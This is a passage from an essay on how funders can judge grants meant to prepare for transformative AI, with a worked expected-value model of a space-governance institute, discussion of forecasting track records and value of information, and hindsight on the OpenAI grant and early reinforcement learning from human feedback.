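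The economist Tyler Cowen has replied that large, foreseeable benefits can still justify an act even when its distant effects are unclear. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen extends the worry, arguing that people who care greatly about the distant future and use ranges of probabilities may be unable to say that a malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children.

The cluelessness objection therefore applies to other choices as well as preparation. Saving children's lives also changes population and politics, and so does leaving the money in a bank. But malaria nets have a large, well-measured benefit this year, even if we ignore the distant future, while a draft treaty on asteroids may have almost no such benefit. The more a project's value depends on the distant future, the more a funder should want it to be reversible or to have some benefit that people can check sooner.

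### A worked evaluation of a space institute

A space-governance institute, of the kind that would analyse how AI affects space and advise treaty negotiators, is a good test because almost every difficulty applies to it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a funder can pay for the institute for three years, and that the same money would do 4 units of good elsewhere. The model has five inputs:

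- W, the chance that the treaty window matters: governments negotiate new rules in time, and the rules still bind when space becomes valuable. The central guess is 10%.
- I, the chance that the institute influences the rules, if the window matters: 5%.
- R, redundancy, the chance that other people or later AI systems would have brought about the same change anyway: 60%.
- H, the chance that the change does harm, for example because it locks in a bad way of dividing resources: 20%.
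- V, the good that a helpful change does, and also the damage that a harmful one does: 10,000 units.

The institute's expected value is:

W × I × (1 − R) × (1 − 2H) × V

The term 1 − 2H is the chance of a helpful change minus the chance of a harmful one. Redundancy reduces the harm as well as the good, because the institute isn't responsible for a bad change that would have happened anyway. The central guesses give 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 10,000 = 12 units, three times as much as the money would do elsewhere.

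The table changes one input at a time and shows when the funder should prefer the alternative.

| Input | Central guess | Plausible range | Expected value across the range | Alternative is better if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty window matters (W) | 10% | 1% to 20% | 1.2 to 24 | below 3.3% |
| Institute has influence (I) | 5% | 2% to 10% | 4.8 to 24 | below 1.7% |
| Redundancy (R) | 60% | 30% to 95% | 21 down to 1.5 | above 87% |
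| Change does harm (H) | 20% | 5% to 45% | 18 down to 2 | above 40% |

Three of the four inputs can reverse the conclusion within their plausible ranges. Influence can't do so alone, so it matters little whether the institute's chance of success is 4% or 6%. Smaller errors can also reverse the conclusion in combination. If W is 5% and redundancy is 80%, the expected value is 3 units and the alternative is better, although neither change would be enough by itself. If the chance of harm exceeds 50%, the institute's expected value is negative, and more influence would lower it further.

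The model leaves out harm that doesn't require a treaty. By explaining how valuable space could become, the institute might lead a government to start grabbing resources there earlier. If that would do 10,000 units of damage, a one in 1,250 chance of causing it lowers the institute's expected value by 8 units, which erases its whole advantage. No expert can tell a chance of one in 1,250 from one in 12,500, so this is a real case of cluelessness.

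It also leaves out some benefits, since the institute's lawyers might advise on a negotiation in 2035 or discover that nobody needs to work on space yet. These benefits would make a small team with transferable skills more attractive than a campaign built around one conference.

The window (W) is the easiest input for a funder to check. If governments have no draft text and have not formally decided to negotiate, W for a treaty in 2027 is probably below 3%, and a three-year institute aimed at that treaty fails the test. V is the hardest input to check because it depends on how much one treaty can change the distant future. The verdict reverses if V is below about 3,300.

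### Models and expert judgement

A rough model like this is mainly useful for showing which disagreements matter. It can't reliably show that a space institute is three times as good as something else. A funder can also list the steps from the work to the benefit without any numbers. Dickens would like to draw a "causal arrow" from a regulation's passage to humanity's survival. For the institute, the steps are that officials read its advice, a government proposes the text, others agree, parliaments ratify it, and countries obey it once space is valuable. The list makes it obvious that better drafting does nothing to get countries to obey.

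Expert judgement can take account of facts that no simple model includes, such as which officials listen. It is also quick, which is useful but risky. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI work and identified 77 organisations in three months. He says he spent only an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. He also has no background in policy, though he spoke to people who do. His review can help a funder decide where to look, but the funder should not treat it as a measurement of what works.

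Experts may also disagree without knowing why. Dickens reports that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default. He doesn't understand their reasons and accepts that he may be missing something important. It would be better to ask each person how advocacy would backfire and what evidence would reveal it than to average their opinions, which wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

Some funders deliberately accept a high rate of failure. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that he began studying old forecasts to inform Open Philanthropy's long-term investments and its "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes can make up for many failed grants. This approach makes results even harder to interpret. If each grant has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that 20 grants will all fail, so a complete lack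 of success is only weak evidence of bad judgement. Start-up investors can at least see which companies succeed, but a funder of preparation might prevent a coup without ever finding out, so there needs to be some other check on whether the funder's reasoning is sound.

### Forecasts and changes in practice

Forecasts of intermediate events are one such check. A funder could ask forecasters whether governments will formally agree by the end of 2028 to negotiate a space treaty. Their forecasts would help to estimate W, and could be checked within a few years. Forecasts are less helpful for estimating influence. If the institute raises the chance of a good clause from 10% to 10.5%, forecasters won't be able to detect the difference.

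People other than the forecaster should score predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares volunteers' ratings of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil with his own. Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions (94%) as correct on one list and 127 of 147 (86%) on another. By the volunteers' ratings, he could claim no more than 50% were correct. The volunteers found slightly more than 10% of the predictions impossible to decide, which is a good reason to agree on exact wording before making a forecast.

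Another method is to check whether a government or company changed what it does. This is closer to the goal than counting papers, but organisations can easily claim too much credit. If five organisations each claim half the credit for the same new law, together they have claimed 250% of it, so some of the claims must be too high.

An outside evaluator could apply the method to Forethought. She could list its proposals on AI character with their dates, then look for later changes in developers' published model specifications. She would ask the people who wrote those changes what they had read and whether they had already planned the changes. She should also look for proposals that developers rejected, since successes alone would show little. Even if Forethought had clearly influenced a new rule, the rule might not be good, so she would need to test how models behave under it.

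### Actions that help in many scenarios

People who can't agree on probabilities can look for actions that do well under most of the estimates. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures that improve decisions in general, as well as narrower ones that seem good in many possible futures.

Suppose that campaigning for a single AGI project does 30 units of good if governments oversee it well and 20 units of harm if they don't. Training officials to use AI does 3 units of good either way. The campaign is better if the chance of good oversight is above 46%. Someone who knows only that the chance is between 30% and 70% can't tell which is better, but she knows that the training does some good.

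This is a sensible way to choose when the downside is large, but it can lead a funder to pass up a project that is better on average. If the chance of good oversight were 50%, the campaign would be worth 5 units on average, 2 more than the cautious funder's choice. A funder could also end up supporting only vague, inoffensive projects. And some projects look safe only because nobody has thought hard about them. For example, training officials is harmful if they use their new skills to watch political opponents, so the funder should look for ways a seemingly safe project could fail.

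### Paying for research that could change the decision

The funder of the space institute could pay for a short study before deciding. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a serious negotiation is coming, in which case W is 40% and the institute is worth 48 units. Otherwise W is zero and the institute is worth nothing. The institute's expected value is still 12 units.

A study that always gave the right answer would let the funder pay for the institute only when it was worthwhile:

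(0.25 × 48) + (0.75 × 4) = 15 units

That is 3 units better than funding the institute straight away. If the study costs a twentieth as much as the institute, the same money would do 0.2 units of good elsewhere, so the study is well worth funding.

A less accurate study could be almost worthless. If it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time in both situations, the funder sometimes pays for a useless institute and sometimes misses a good one. The expected result is (0.20 × 48) + (0.65 × 4) = 12.2 units, and the gain of 0.2 units only just covers the cost. Research has no value for a grant decision that it can't change, so before paying for it, a funder should ask which results would change the decision and how likely the research is to get them right.

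Research can also reveal possibilities that nobody had included in the model. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) analyses someone who knows there are explanations she hasn't thought of. She can't describe them, but she can estimate how likely each action is to produce a surprise, and guess how valuable it would be if she had to abandon her present beliefs. She may then reasonably accept a lower payoff now for a better chance of learning something that improves later decisions.

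Suppose a pilot project has a direct value of 2 units and a 10% chance of such a surprise, while a routine project has a direct value of 4 and a 1% chance. If a surprise is worth 30 units, the pilot is worth 5 in total and the routine project 4.3. The 30 is little more than a guess, and an enthusiastic researcher could justify almost any pilot by choosing a larger number. Still, the chance of a surprise is a good reason to prefer a small trial of, say, an AI treaty inspector to another paper about how one might work.

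### How well past forecasters did

All these methods depend partly on how well people can predict distant events. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a test of this, in which Karnofsky asked Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They are famous mainly for entertaining fiction, so choosing them avoids looking only at people who became famous for being right.

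In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, which covered roughly a third of the authors' non-fiction and none of their fiction. Arb judged whether each prediction had come true, how difficult it had been, and whether it was about technology itself or technology's effects on the economy or culture. The table gives the share of predictions made at least 30 years ahead that were correct, excluding ambiguous ones. The economy and culture column was calculated by subtracting the technology predictions from the total.

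| Author | All predictions | Technology itself | Economy and culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly good and Heinlein's bad. He thinks this record is good enough for people to take forecasts about transformative AI seriously, especially since recent forecasters have put far more work into their predictions.

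His conclusion is reasonable but limited. There is no clear standard for a good score, because a 45% success rate is excellent for surprising predictions and poor for obvious ones. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average time horizon. Counting ambiguous predictions as failures would lower Asimov's overall score from 44% to 35%.

The most worrying result for preparation is that all three authors predicted the economy and culture less accurately than technology. Some of the samples are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the gap matters because preparing for AI requires predicting how parliaments, markets and armies will respond to a new technology, as well as whether it will exist.

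Professional forecasters have a mixed record too. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's well-known 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, got about 45% of its predictions right, according to a 2002 paper that Karnofsky cites. Karnofsky reports that Muehlhauser considers Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident, because he thinks they were 90% to 95% sure of their predictions. Karnofsky puts more weight on how interesting the correct predictions were. Both can be right, but overconfidence is more dangerous to a detailed plan. If a plan depends on three independent predictions, it has a 73% chance of working when each is 90% likely, but only a 9% chance when each is 45% likely.

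Novelists may be a poor guide to what policy specialists can do. Open Philanthropy also chose 17 documents from governments, industry bodies and analysis firms, and asked Bryce Space and Technology to analyse at least 400 of the forecasts in them that looked ten or more years ahead. Such studies are more relevant to a treaty planner, especially if they also record what people did because of the forecasts.

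### Early biosecurity and AI safety in hindsight

The COVID pandemic severely tested biosecurity preparations in 2020. Researchers who had spent years studying an earlier coronavirus, MERS, already knew how to stabilise the protein that COVID vaccines would target, which helped companies design vaccines within weeks. Their work was valuable even though MERS never caused a global pandemic. The American government's mask stockpile was less successful because officials had used up much of it during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced it. An evaluator could have rated the stockpile highly in 2008, so preparations that can deteriorate need repeated checks.

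MacAskill compares the newer areas of preparation with AI takeover and biorisk, which have become established fields since 2014. Their growth is evidence that early work can attract people and money, but weaker evidence that it reduced risk.

Early AI safety work also shows that it can remain unclear whether an effort did more good or harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined its board, partly in the hope of making the company more careful. OpenAI later became one of the main competitors in the AI race. The grant may have improved its safety work, sped up its progress, or both, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without it.

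Research is no easier to judge. Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how to train AI systems from people's comparisons of their behaviour, partly to make AI pursue goals that are hard to specify. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. It made language models more helpful, less likely to produce harmful answers, and far more profitable. Nine years after the research was published, experts still disagree about whether it made the world safer.
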